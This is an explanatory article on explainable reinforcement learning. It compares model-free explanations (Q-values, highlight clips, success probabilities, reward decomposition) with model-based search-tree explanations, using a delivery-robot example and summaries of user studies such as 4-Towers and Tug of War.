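# Model-free and model-based explanations of reinforcement learning agents: what each lets human assessors conclude

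## How reinforcement learning agents decide, and what an assessor needs to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, takes an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. Over many repetitions, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play backgammon, Go and StarCraft, and to control robots.

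Many of these agents store what they have learned in neural networks, and people can't read the reasons for a decision directly from a network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such decisions understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. One useful way to sort the explanations is by whether they show a predicted future. A model-free explanation covers only what the agent does, the outcomes it gets and how highly it rates each action. A model-based explanation also shows the states and events that the agent's model predicts after each action. The difference matters most to an assessor, a person who must judge whether to rely on an agent, and in which situations.

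### The parts of a decision

A delivery robot at a junction can take a road or a bridge. The road is always worth 8. The bridge is worth 10 if it is open but only 2 if it is closed, because the robot then has to turn back. The robot cannot see the bridge from the junction. It believes the bridge is closed with probability 0.1, meaning only that its software contains that number and calculates with it. It therefore rates the bridge at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and takes the bridge because 9.2 is more than 8.

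Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, which Saulières defines by its states, actions, reward function and transition function. A state, s, is the information available to the agent, such as "at the junction, carrying a parcel". "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. An action, a, is one of the options in that state, here taking the road or the bridge. The reward, R(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

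The transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The environment has a true transition function, which the agent usually does not know. The agent's transition model is its own version of this function, either learned or programmed in. In the robot's transition model, p(across | junction, bridge) = 0.9 and p(turned back | junction, bridge) = 0.1.

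A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting. It can assign one action to each state, π(s) = a, or a probability to each action in a given state, π(a | s).

Rewards arrive one at a time, and an agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would often do badly. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

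Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

The Q-value of an action, often just called its value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

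Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The E stands for "expected value", an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. If the agent acts as well as possible after the first step, its Q-values satisfy a version of Bellman's equation, which ties the worth of an action to the worth of the states it may lead to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The equation adds the immediate reward to the worth of each possible next state, weighted by its probability and assuming the best action there. The robot's sum is a simple case in which there is no reward at the junction, γ is 1, and the two possible next states are worth 10 and 2.

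### Acting without a model, and acting with one

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first classifies algorithms as model-free or model-based. Both kinds can lead a robot to choose the same bridge, but they reach that decision in quite different ways.

A model-free agent picks actions from learned values or a learned policy, without predicting the states that will follow. Q-learning is the standard example. The agent keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step:

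Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between what the agent just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose a model-free robot learns this way with α = 0.1, treating each whole trip as a single step, and its estimate for the bridge is 9.2. A trip over an open bridge raises the estimate to 9.28, and a trip to a closed one lowers it to 8.48. If the bridge is open nine times out of ten, the nine small rises offset the one large fall, and the estimate stays around 9.2. At the junction, the robot compares its two estimates and takes the action with the larger one, written argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

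This robot behaves just like the one that calculates with a probability of 0.1, but it contains no such probability. Although the closures are included in the average, nobody could recover their frequency from the 9.2 alone.

Some model-free agents do not have Q-values. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes value-based methods as defining the policy only implicitly, through the value function, and policy optimisation methods as representing the policy directly and adjusting it to increase reward. A policy trained purely by policy optimisation outputs an action, or a probability for each action, but does not estimate the value of any action. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by training a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic).

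A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions with a transition model and uses those predictions to plan. Often it must first learn the model from experience, though its designers can supply one in some cases, such as a board game with fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to choose an action using the model. The agent can work out a policy by dynamic programming, which solves Bellman's equation piece by piece, or it can search ahead from the current state. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues built a StarCraft-based agent for their studies of explainable AI (XAI), described in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. This agent searches ahead at each decision point, when it must choose an action.

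The planning robot calculates its 9.2 at the junction, while the model-free robot looks it up. If the 0.1 in the planning robot's model is changed, its next decision will reflect the change, but the model-free robot would need many more trips before its estimate did. Model-free methods can need a lot of interaction with the environment to find a good policy, which is a serious drawback when each trial involves a real machine. However, a plan based on a bad model can be worse than no plan, so the model-free agent may well perform better where a decent model is hard to build.

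Some model-based agents do not use their model to compare possible actions before acting. Dreamer, a family of agents that *Reinforcement Learning* discusses, learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on trajectories that the model generates. The policy then picks each action without searching over alternatives. MuZero, which is also classed as model-based, searches with its learned model before it acts. This difference matters to someone who wants an explanation of a particular decision, because only MuZero compares predicted futures when it decides. An explainer could show what a Dreamer agent's model predicts for the rejected actions, but those predictions played no part in the choice.

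### What an assessor wants to conclude

Dodge and colleagues describe the assessor's problem as judging in what circumstances you would want this AI to make decisions on your behalf. Their participants knew real-time strategy games but had no training in AI. Most assessors are probably in a similar position. A logistics manager, for example, knows the roads and the bridge far better than she knows Q-learning.

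The assessor may ask that question to work out what the agent will do next, why it acted as it did, where its reasoning is wrong, or when to rely on it.

To predict or explain anything an agent does, an assessor needs a mental model, a working idea of how the agent decides. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested participants' mental models by asking them to predict the agent's choice at each of 14 decision points and, at the end of the session, to describe in writing how the agent worked. According to them, a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour, and a very good one lets the person predict it.

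That ordering seems right for unfamiliar situations but doubtful for familiar ones. Anyone who has watched the robot take the bridge twenty times can predict that it will do so again without knowing why. A correct prediction is therefore rather weak evidence of understanding, unless habit and reasoning would lead to different actions in that situation. An assessor may also understand that the robot weighs a gain in value against a chance of closure, yet predict wrongly because she does not know the numbers.

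A fault is an error in the agent's reasoning, as distinct from the bad action it may cause. A robot that drives up to a closed bridge may have made no mistake, since it estimated that the bridge would be closed on one trip in ten. Another robot may get across every day for a month even though its estimate of the risk is badly wrong. An assessor who sees only results will therefore blame some sound decisions and pass some unsound ones. To do better, she needs access to something the agent calculated in reaching its decision.

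Deciding when to rely on the agent is the assessor's hardest task, because it concerns situations she has not yet watched. A useful answer includes conditions, such as sending the robot out on ordinary days but not after heavy rain. A record of successes on ordinary days gives little support for keeping it in after rain. For that, she has to know what the agent's choice depends on and whether rain changes it.

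### The agent and its explanation

An explanation is often of the same type as the agent it explains, model-free or model-based, but all four combinations of agent and explanation exist.

| | Model-free explanation: behaviour, outcomes, values | Model-based explanation: predicted states and events |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | The agent's learned Q-values for the available actions | An added model: a causal or transition model that the explainer builds for the agent |
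| Model-based agent | The values of the available actions, with the predictions behind them hidden | The predictions that the agent planned on, usually as a search tree |

The study by Anderson and colleagues belongs in the top left cell. They explained a model-free agent with its Q-values. They split each Q-value into parts because a single number shows how strongly the agent prefers an action, but not the rewards and penalties behind that preference.

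*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) belongs in the top right. It reports an experiment with 30 people, split evenly into three groups. One group received a plain description of an agent's behaviour in StarCraft II, another received explanations based on states and actions, and the third received explanations based on a causal model. They then had to predict the agent's next action in new situations. The causal model represents how one thing in the game causes another, and the agent does not need one to play.

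Dodge and colleagues made their comparison within the bottom row, in the research that also produced the assessment procedure After-Action Review for AI. One group of participants could explore the search tree, the branching record of actions, replies and predicted states. The other group used the same interface with the tree cut to a depth of one, so they saw only the available actions and their values. This has an advantage over comparing a model-free agent with a planning one, because two different agents would play differently, and that could explain any difference in what participants understood.

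The word "model" is ambiguous here. Saulières, in line with common usage, calls an explanation method "model-agnostic" if it treats the agent as a black box and works from its observed behaviour or from a substitute for its policy. "Model" in that phrase means the trained agent, not a model the agent uses to predict future states, so a model-agnostic method can also be applied to a planning agent.

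### Fidelity and model accuracy

An explanation can mislead an assessor in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can misdescribe how the agent decides, or it can accurately describe an agent whose predictions about the world are wrong.

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the way the agent decides. Two standards used by Anderson and colleagues help define it. A sound explanation contains nothing but the truth about the agent, and a complete one contains the whole truth. A planning agent's action values, shown alone, are sound but incomplete. Dodge and colleagues point out that the full search tree is both sound and complete. But it is also enormous, so their display let people explore it from a subset of the possible actions. In practice, then, a model-based explanation of a planning agent is also less than complete, so that people can read it.

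With an added model, soundness is also in doubt, because the explainer's model may differ from what goes on inside the agent. One check is to compare the model's behaviour with the agent's. *MARLeME* (2020) presents a software library that extracts readable stand-in policies from trained agents. For Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, it plots the actions of the stand-in and the original agent in every possible state, so a user can see exactly where they disagree. Only simple tasks allow such a complete comparison. Even a perfect match would not show that the stand-in chooses its actions the way the agent does, since two policies can agree on every action and arrive at it differently, as the two versions of the robot do.

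Model accuracy is how well a transition model matches the real environment. An explanation that gives the robot's estimate of the chance that the bridge is closed as 0.1 has high fidelity if the robot did calculate with 0.1. The model's accuracy depends on how often the bridge is actually closed, and the assessor has to look outside the robot to find that out.

Some inaccuracy is almost inevitable, because a learned model is nearly always too simple to represent the true environment. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a problem called objective mismatch, in which the model is trained to predict accurately overall, while the agent needs accurate predictions of whatever affects its choices. If the states are images, a model of limited capacity may do best on its training measure by predicting background pixels correctly at the expense of small moving objects, which may be what the agent has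 to steer around. A good average prediction score therefore does not guarantee that the model is accurate about whatever decides the choice between the road and the bridge.

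## Explaining an agent by its outcomes and values

A model-free explanation contains no transition model, so assessors cannot be misled by an inaccurate one. Researchers have built such explanations at several levels of detail, from a handful of video clips to a separate value for each future time step. Assessors can use the extra detail to rule out some expectations the agent might have, but they cannot tell from it which events the agent expects.

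### Clips of behaviour

The simplest way to explain an agent is to show a recording of it at work. Most of any recording is dull, because a delivery robot spends hours on stretches where nearly any action would do. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It takes in simulated runs and the agent's Q-values, and it produces a short video. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the algorithm's measure of a state's importance:

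I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. At the robot's junction, this is 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. On a quay where one wrong turn would put the robot in the river, the gap would be much larger, so the quay would take priority over the junction in the video. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of states and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. It also keeps the moments around each state, so the assessor sees a short scene. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the video and keeps the more important of the two. Without this comparison, five nearly identical scenes could fill the summary.

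The Q-values are used only to choose the scenes, and the assessor never sees them. An error in the values can therefore exclude the scenes that would reveal it. If the robot's values wrongly rate stopping and driving on as about equal at a level crossing, the crossing gets an importance near zero and is left out of the summary. Because the clips are chosen by importance, they are also a poor guide to how often events happen. An assessor who sees the robot turn back in one clip out of five learns very little about how often the bridge is closed.

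Clips help people compare agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original user study of HIGHLIGHTS, in which participants watched summaries of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. They judged the agents' relative performance better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from other kinds of summary.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (first published in 2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on 133 people recruited online. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. Each participant watched five scenes per agent. About half saw scenes that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose, and the others saw scenes drawn at random from play. Half of each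 group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision.

Participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. In another task, participants saw two agents at a time and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. Among people without saliency maps, those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes chose the better player significantly more often. The saliency maps made no significant difference, although there was slight evidence that they improved written descriptions of strategy when the scenes were well chosen. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One did not know whether to prefer an AI that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

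In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw a summary of an agent's actions in either a grid world or a simulator of HIV treatment, then had to predict its actions in other states. This is harder than choosing the better of two agents. The researchers chose the summaries using two accounts of how viewers might generalise, either by expecting the agent to act as it did in similar states or by working out what it was trying to achieve. The best summary may differ between these two kinds of viewer.

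HIGHLIGHTS, now eight years old, is still a standard point of comparison. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that earlier summary methods need a discrete set of actions, and proposes another measure for comparing two agents. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which lets users query an agent's behaviour, and compares it with HIGHLIGHTS in a fault-finding task. All of these methods need behaviour that people can watch. Summaries suit visual tasks, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, but not agents such as personal assistants.

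### One value for each action

A more detailed explanation shows the Q-values themselves. The assessor sees a number beside each action, here 9.2 for the bridge and 8 for the road, and learns which action the agent prefers and by how much. An explainer can make the same display for a planning agent by hiding its search tree, as Dodge and colleagues did for one of their groups.

What she cannot learn is why the bridge is worth 9.2. Under what we can call belief A, the bridge is closed with probability 0.1 and a closed bridge is worth 2, as before. Under belief B, the bridge is closed with probability 0.4, but a closed bridge is worth 8, perhaps because there is a good detour. An open bridge is worth 10 either way:

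Belief A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Belief B: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2

The two displays are identical, and the robot behaves the same way in both cases. If the company then starts to deliver frozen food, which spoils if the robot has to turn back, reaching a closed bridge becomes worth 0. A planner with belief A values the bridge at 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and still takes it. A planner with belief B values it at 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 and takes the road, which is still worth 8.

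Many other beliefs are consistent with a value of 9.2. If the bridge is closed with probability p, a closed bridge must be worth 10 − 0.8/p to give that total. After the change, the bridge is worth 10(1 − p), which is more than 8 only if p is below 0.2.

| Probability closed | Worth if closed | Value of bridge now | Value if a closed bridge is worth 0 | Choice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
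| 0.1 (belief A) | 2 | 9.2 | 9.0 | Bridge |
| 0.2 | 6 | 9.2 | 8.0 | Either |
| 0.4 (belief B) | 8 | 9.2 | 6.0 | Road |

An assessor who knew that a closed bridge was worth 2 could work backwards to the probability of 0.1, but only because this example has just two outcomes. With three or more, a single value is not enough to determine the probabilities, even if she knows what every outcome is worth. Attempts to recover an agent's expectations from its value function face the same problem.

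A model-free robot has neither belief, so it keeps taking the bridge at first after the change. If the bridge is really closed one time in ten, the estimate settles around 9.0. If it is closed four times in ten, the estimate eventually falls below 8 and the robot switches to the road. The assessor can't tell from the 9.2 which will happen.

### The probability of success

Q-values also have a more basic problem: most people don't know what they mean. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable robotic systems* that a Q-value has meaning in terms of the reward function but not necessarily in terms of the task. A robot might turn left because that action has the highest available value, −0.181, but this number wouldn't help a layperson understand the choice. They propose giving the probability that the action leads to success instead, and describe three ways to get it.

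The most direct way is to count. The robot stores every action it takes in every state during training. The probability of success for an action in a given state is then

Pₛ = Tₛ / Tₜ

where Tₜ is the number of times the robot took that action there and Tₛ is the number of those times that belonged to a run that reached the goal. The count includes clumsy early attempts, so it may well understate how often the trained robot succeeds. It also takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, with a similar update rule in which a marker for success takes the place of the reward. The cheapest method calculates an estimate from the Q-value alone:

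P̂ₛ ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q(s, a) / Rᵀ) + 1

Here Rᵀ is the total reward for finishing the task, and the method sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With a total reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%. In three simulated robot tasks, Cruz and colleagues found that both methods that use fewer computing resources gave results close to those from counting.

The choice of method matters for the delivery robot. If success means crossing without turning back, counting gives a success probability of about 90% for a bridge that is closed one time in ten and about 60% for one that is closed four times in ten, so the assessor can tell the two situations apart. The formula, with the total reward taken as 10, gives 98% for both, because its only input from the robot's experience is the Q-value, which is 9.2 in both cases. Converting a Q-value to a probability does not recover the information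 lost when the agent averaged its outcomes. Even the counted probability leaves out how bad a failure would be.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked people to rate the usefulness of these explanations from 0 to 10. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who rushed. Each participant saw eight robot actions across four scenarios, such as a robot crossing a small island or a robot arm sorting objects by colour. Each action came with an explanation that used either a Q-value or a probability, chosen at random. On the island, for example, participants read that the robot went east either because that action had a Q-value of −0.411 or because it gave a 65.6% chance of reaching the goal.

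The 84 participants who rated their expertise in machine learning at 2 or below gave the Q-value explanations an average rating of 1.94 and the probability explanations 7.56. Among the 22 who rated their expertise at 8 or above, the averages were 7.33 and 8.36. The significance tests compared ratings with the midpoint of the scale, not the two types of explanation with each other. The gap of more than five points among the non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one-point gap among the 22 experts is much less certain to be real.

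The Q-value explanations were also a rather weak baseline. Half of them gave a single number, such as −0.411, which nobody can judge as good or bad without knowing the alternatives. Non-experts rated Q-value explanations 1.38 when they gave one value and 2.50 when they compared two actions, so a comparison helped a little. A more serious limitation is that the trial measured whether people found an explanation useful, not whether they understood the robot any better. A figure of 65.6% certainly feels more informative than −0.411, but it may not lead to better predictions, and Cruz and colleagues left tests of comprehension for future work.

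Success probabilities also depend on the task having a clear end. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) applied the formula to agents that had to destroy a swarm in a continuing task. The actions' probabilities all fell between 0.678 and 0.688, so they barely help an assessor explain why the agent chose one action over another.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

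Reward decomposition keeps the Q-value but shows what it consists of. The designers sort rewards into types, such as points for damaging an enemy and penalties for damaging a friend. The agent then learns a separate value for each type c, and its overall value is the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent chooses the action whose parts have the largest sum, so the parts determine its choice. The assessor sees a group of positive and negative bars for each action and can compare the gains and losses behind a choice.

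The robot's designers could separate the basic value of a trip from the penalty for turning back. The bridge would then get a bar of +10 for the trip and one of −0.8 for turning back. This improves on the single value of 9.2 because it shows the assessor that the robot's values take closures into account. But the bars are the same under belief A, a penalty of 8 with probability 0.1, and belief B, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.4, since both average 0.8. Unless the assessor knows the size of the penalty, they can't tell a rare, large penalty from a frequent, small one.

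### The 4-Towers experiment

The best-known test of reward decomposition with people is the 4-Towers experiment, which Anderson and colleagues first reported in 2019. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment at greater length and adds measures of effort and an analysis of how participants made their predictions.

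The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants. At each decision point, it has to attack an object in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent learned values for six types of reward over 30,000 training games.

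The 124 participants were students at Oregon State University. None was a computer science major or had taken an AI course, though 97 had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. They were split into four groups. The control group saw only the game and the agent's actions, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. The software made the maps by changing one property of an object, such as its size or which side it was on, and measuring how much the agent's values changed.

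At each of the 14 decision points, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They saw what the agent did, along with any explanation, only after making their prediction, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. The researchers scored participants' final descriptions of the agent against four basic ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

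Only the group with both explanations had significantly better mental-model scores than the control group (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not see the bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). These pooled results suggest that the bars helped more than the maps, but they include the people who saw both, so they are not evidence that bars alone are enough to improve scores.

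The prediction results were much less consistent. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, each of the four groups did best at some decision points, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At four of the 14 decision points, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. One member of the control group correctly predicted an attack because the target had the lowest health of the enemies. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's health, friend or enemy status and the enemies' health, and predicted incorrectly.

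Reward bars did help with one of the agent's odd habits. It ignored enemy tanks, even one attacking a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. Most participants expected it to defend the city, but those who had seen reward bars were more likely to realise that a fort would bring more points. None of the six reward types involves tanks, which may be why the bars made this easier to see. At another decision point the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every participant who had only reward bars predicted its choice wrongly.

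The bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. People who saw them often predicted an action by imagining what the next set of bars would look like, and those who saw only the bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less than the other groups. They had learned to reason about the agent's scores, which is useful only if they guess the scores correctly.

The explanations also took effort to use. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. The group with both explanations ran out of time at 17 decision points in total, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. That group had 24 bars, with five saliency maps for each, and could see four rows of maps, while the saliency group saw one. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of combining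 two kinds of explanation from the burden of seeing so much at once. The display would be even bigger with far more than four possible actions.

The most interesting result for an assessor concerns a fault. The agent's values included large penalties for damaging its own side, even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to SARSA, the learning algorithm. For each type of reward, SARSA makes the update

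Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the agent will really take next. Q-learning would use the best available action there instead. During training the agent sometimes acted at random in order to explore, at first 90% of the time and by the end 10%. Some of those random actions hit friendly units, and the penalties fed back into the values of earlier actions. The random actions stopped after training, but the penalties were still in the values.

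Eight participants noticed the exaggerated penalties. All eight had seen reward bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who had. So values can expose some faults, provided that the fault shows up in a type of reward that has its own bar. But the bars didn't show which future events the values reflected. One participant suggested that the agent was afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would have to do a lot of damage to its own side. That was a sensible guess, but the researchers traced the exaggerated penalties to random actions during training, which no participant could have learned about from the bars.

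Later work has strengthened the case for reward bars, at least for judging what an agent prefers. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities and asked people to identify those priorities. In a driving game, for instance, participants had to say whether an agent prioritized speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. The analysis covered 127 people for the driving game and 159 for Pacman. Participants saw scenes chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars.

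The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Combining the two was no better overall than showing bars with random scenes, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants with bars and HIGHLIGHTS answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those with bars and random scenes, but the margins of error overlapped. Participants with bars answered more accurately than those with HIGHLIGHTS videos but were no more confident or satisfied, which is another reason to be careful with ratings like those in the trial of success probabilities.

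Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. When participants are asked which reward matters most to an agent, a chart of its expected rewards nearly gives them the answer. The benefit was much less clear for the 4-Towers participants, who had to predict actions in new situations.

### Splitting the value by time

An explainer can also split a Q-value according to when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls this temporal reward decomposition. The agent's network outputs a list instead of one number. The first entry is the reward the agent expects from the current step, the next is the discounted reward it expects one step later, and so on for N steps. A final entry covers all later rewards.

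Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look much alike. The lists do not:

Down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]

Up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

The assessor can now see that the drone goes down because the coins come sooner. Towers and colleagues prove that the entries always add up to the Q-value, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An assessor can't work out the entries from the Q-value alone. If rewards come in a known size, an entry also shows how confident the agent is of getting one. For example, if the only possible reward at a step is 1 point, an expected reward of 0.6 before discounting means the agent estimates a 60% chance of getting it.

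The method requires changing the agent. Towers and colleagues took agents that others had trained on Atari games and retrained them to output the list, with little loss of performance. The retrained agent chooses actions by adding up its list, so the explanation shows numbers that the agent uses. However, the list explains the retrained agent, not the original one. Long tasks also need long lists. Grouping several steps into one entry shortens the list but makes the timing less precise.

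A chart of 40 expected rewards is hard for a layperson to read. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) uses a language model to summarise the rewards in words. He also develops video explanations that show what happened after similar decisions in the agent's past. In a survey, 100 people tried to identify a Pacman agent's goal from explanations of its decisions, and they did significantly better with his explanations than with two existing methods. However, the language model may introduce errors by misdescribing the numbers.

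For the delivery robot, the timing of expected rewards can show a difference between beliefs A and B that the reward bars could not. Suppose the reward arrives after one step if the bridge is open and after three steps if the robot has to turn back. With no discounting, and leaving out the empty entry for the junction, the list for the bridge is [9.0, 0, 0.2] under belief A and [6.0, 0, 3.2] under belief B. Both lists total 9.2, but the assessor can see that the robot expects nearly all of its reward early under belief A and about a third of it late under belief B. If she also knew that the late reward comes from trips on which the bridge was closed, she could predict the effect of the frozen food by crossing out the last entry and comparing the remaining 9.0 or 6.0 with the road's 8. But the list contains only amounts and times, so she cannot learn this from it.

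## Explaining an agent by the future it predicts

A model-based explanation shows the predicted events that lead to the rewards. For the delivery robot, it would show two branches under "bridge", one for getting across and one for turning back, each with its probability and value. An assessor who reads this can immediately tell whether the robot holds belief A or belief B, and she can work out how frozen food would affect the robot's choice.

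The robot's tree has two branches and looks one step ahead. Trees for harder problems can be so large that it isn't obvious people can use them. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, found no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations. They studied the trees of an agent that plays a game called Tug of War.

### The Tug of War game

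Researchers at Oregon State University built Tug of War inside the strategy game StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base, or nexus, at their own end of each lane. A game lasts at most 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Before each round there is a decision point, when both players choose what to buy. They do not control their troops, which appear behind the nexus, march down the lane and attack whatever they meet. A player wins by destroying either enemy nexus. If all four nexuses survive the 40 rounds, the player with the weakest nexus loses.

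*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) lists prices of 50 minerals for a building that produces marines, 75 for one that produces banelings, and 200 for one that produces immortals. Each player receives 100 minerals a round and can buy up to three pylons, which each add 75 more a round. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. Each building supplies one unit in every later round, so an early purchase affects the rest of the game. Players can build in only one lane at a time, and neither learns the other's choice until both have committed.

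A player with plenty of minerals may have tens of thousands of possible purchases. The fighting is also partly random, so the result of a clash between two groups is hard to predict.

The agent works from a summary of the game rather than from the screen. Its designers included the round number, the health of each nexus, the agent's own unspent minerals, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of troops of each type in each quarter of each lane. The summary omits some detail, such as the health of individual units, but people can read everything in it. The agent predicts future states in the same terms, so its predictions can serve as an explanation.

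### One decision, step by step

The agent has three learned functions. The action ranker scores a purchase in a given state. The transition model takes a state and both players' purchases, and returns the state at the next decision point. The leaf evaluation estimates the probability of winning from a given state. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, describe how the agent combines them, and Lam and colleagues give the exact number of actions it considers in each round:

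1. The agent ranks all the purchases it can afford and keeps the best 20.
2. It ranks the enemy's purchases from the enemy's point of view and keeps the best 10.
3. For each of the 200 pairs, the transition model predicts the state at the next decision point.
4. From each predicted state, the agent repeats the process with 5 purchases of its own and 3 replies.
5. The leaf evaluation scores the resulting 3,000 final states.
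6. Minimax carries the scores back to the present.

Minimax is a standard rule for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the agent always picks the action that is best for itself and the enemy always picks the reply that is worst for the agent:

V(s) = maxₐ min_b V(T(s, a, b))

Here a is the agent's purchase, b is the enemy's, and T is the transition model. At the final states, V is the leaf evaluation. Minimax uses only the enemy's most damaging reply, rather than averaging over everything that might happen next as Bellman's equation does.

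A small invented tree shows the calculation. Suppose that in the first round the agent can buy marines or an immortal building, and the enemy can reply with banelings or marines. In the second round, the agent can build again or save, and the enemy again has two replies, so each row below ends in two leaf values.

| First purchase | Enemy's reply | Second choice | Leaf values | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
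| Marines | Banelings | Build | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Marines | Banelings | Save | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Marines | Marines | Build | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Marines | Marines | Save | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Immortal | Banelings | Build | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Immortal | Banelings | Save | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Immortal | Marines | Build | 0.72, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Immortal | Marines | Save | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60 |

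In the second round, building is the better choice in every case. If the agent starts with marines, its position is therefore worth 0.55 if the enemy chooses banelings and 0.80 if the enemy chooses marines. If it starts with an immortal building, the two values are 0.65 and 0.62. The enemy picks whichever option leaves the agent with the lower value, so the agent buys the immortal building, which is worth 0.62, rather than marines, which are worth 0.55.

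Marines lead to the highest leaf value in the table, and they would also have the higher value if the agent averaged over the enemy's first replies (0.675 against 0.635). The agent doesn't choose them because, under minimax, it assumes that the enemy will answer with banelings. This assumption is cautious, since a real opponent has to choose before it knows what the agent has bought.

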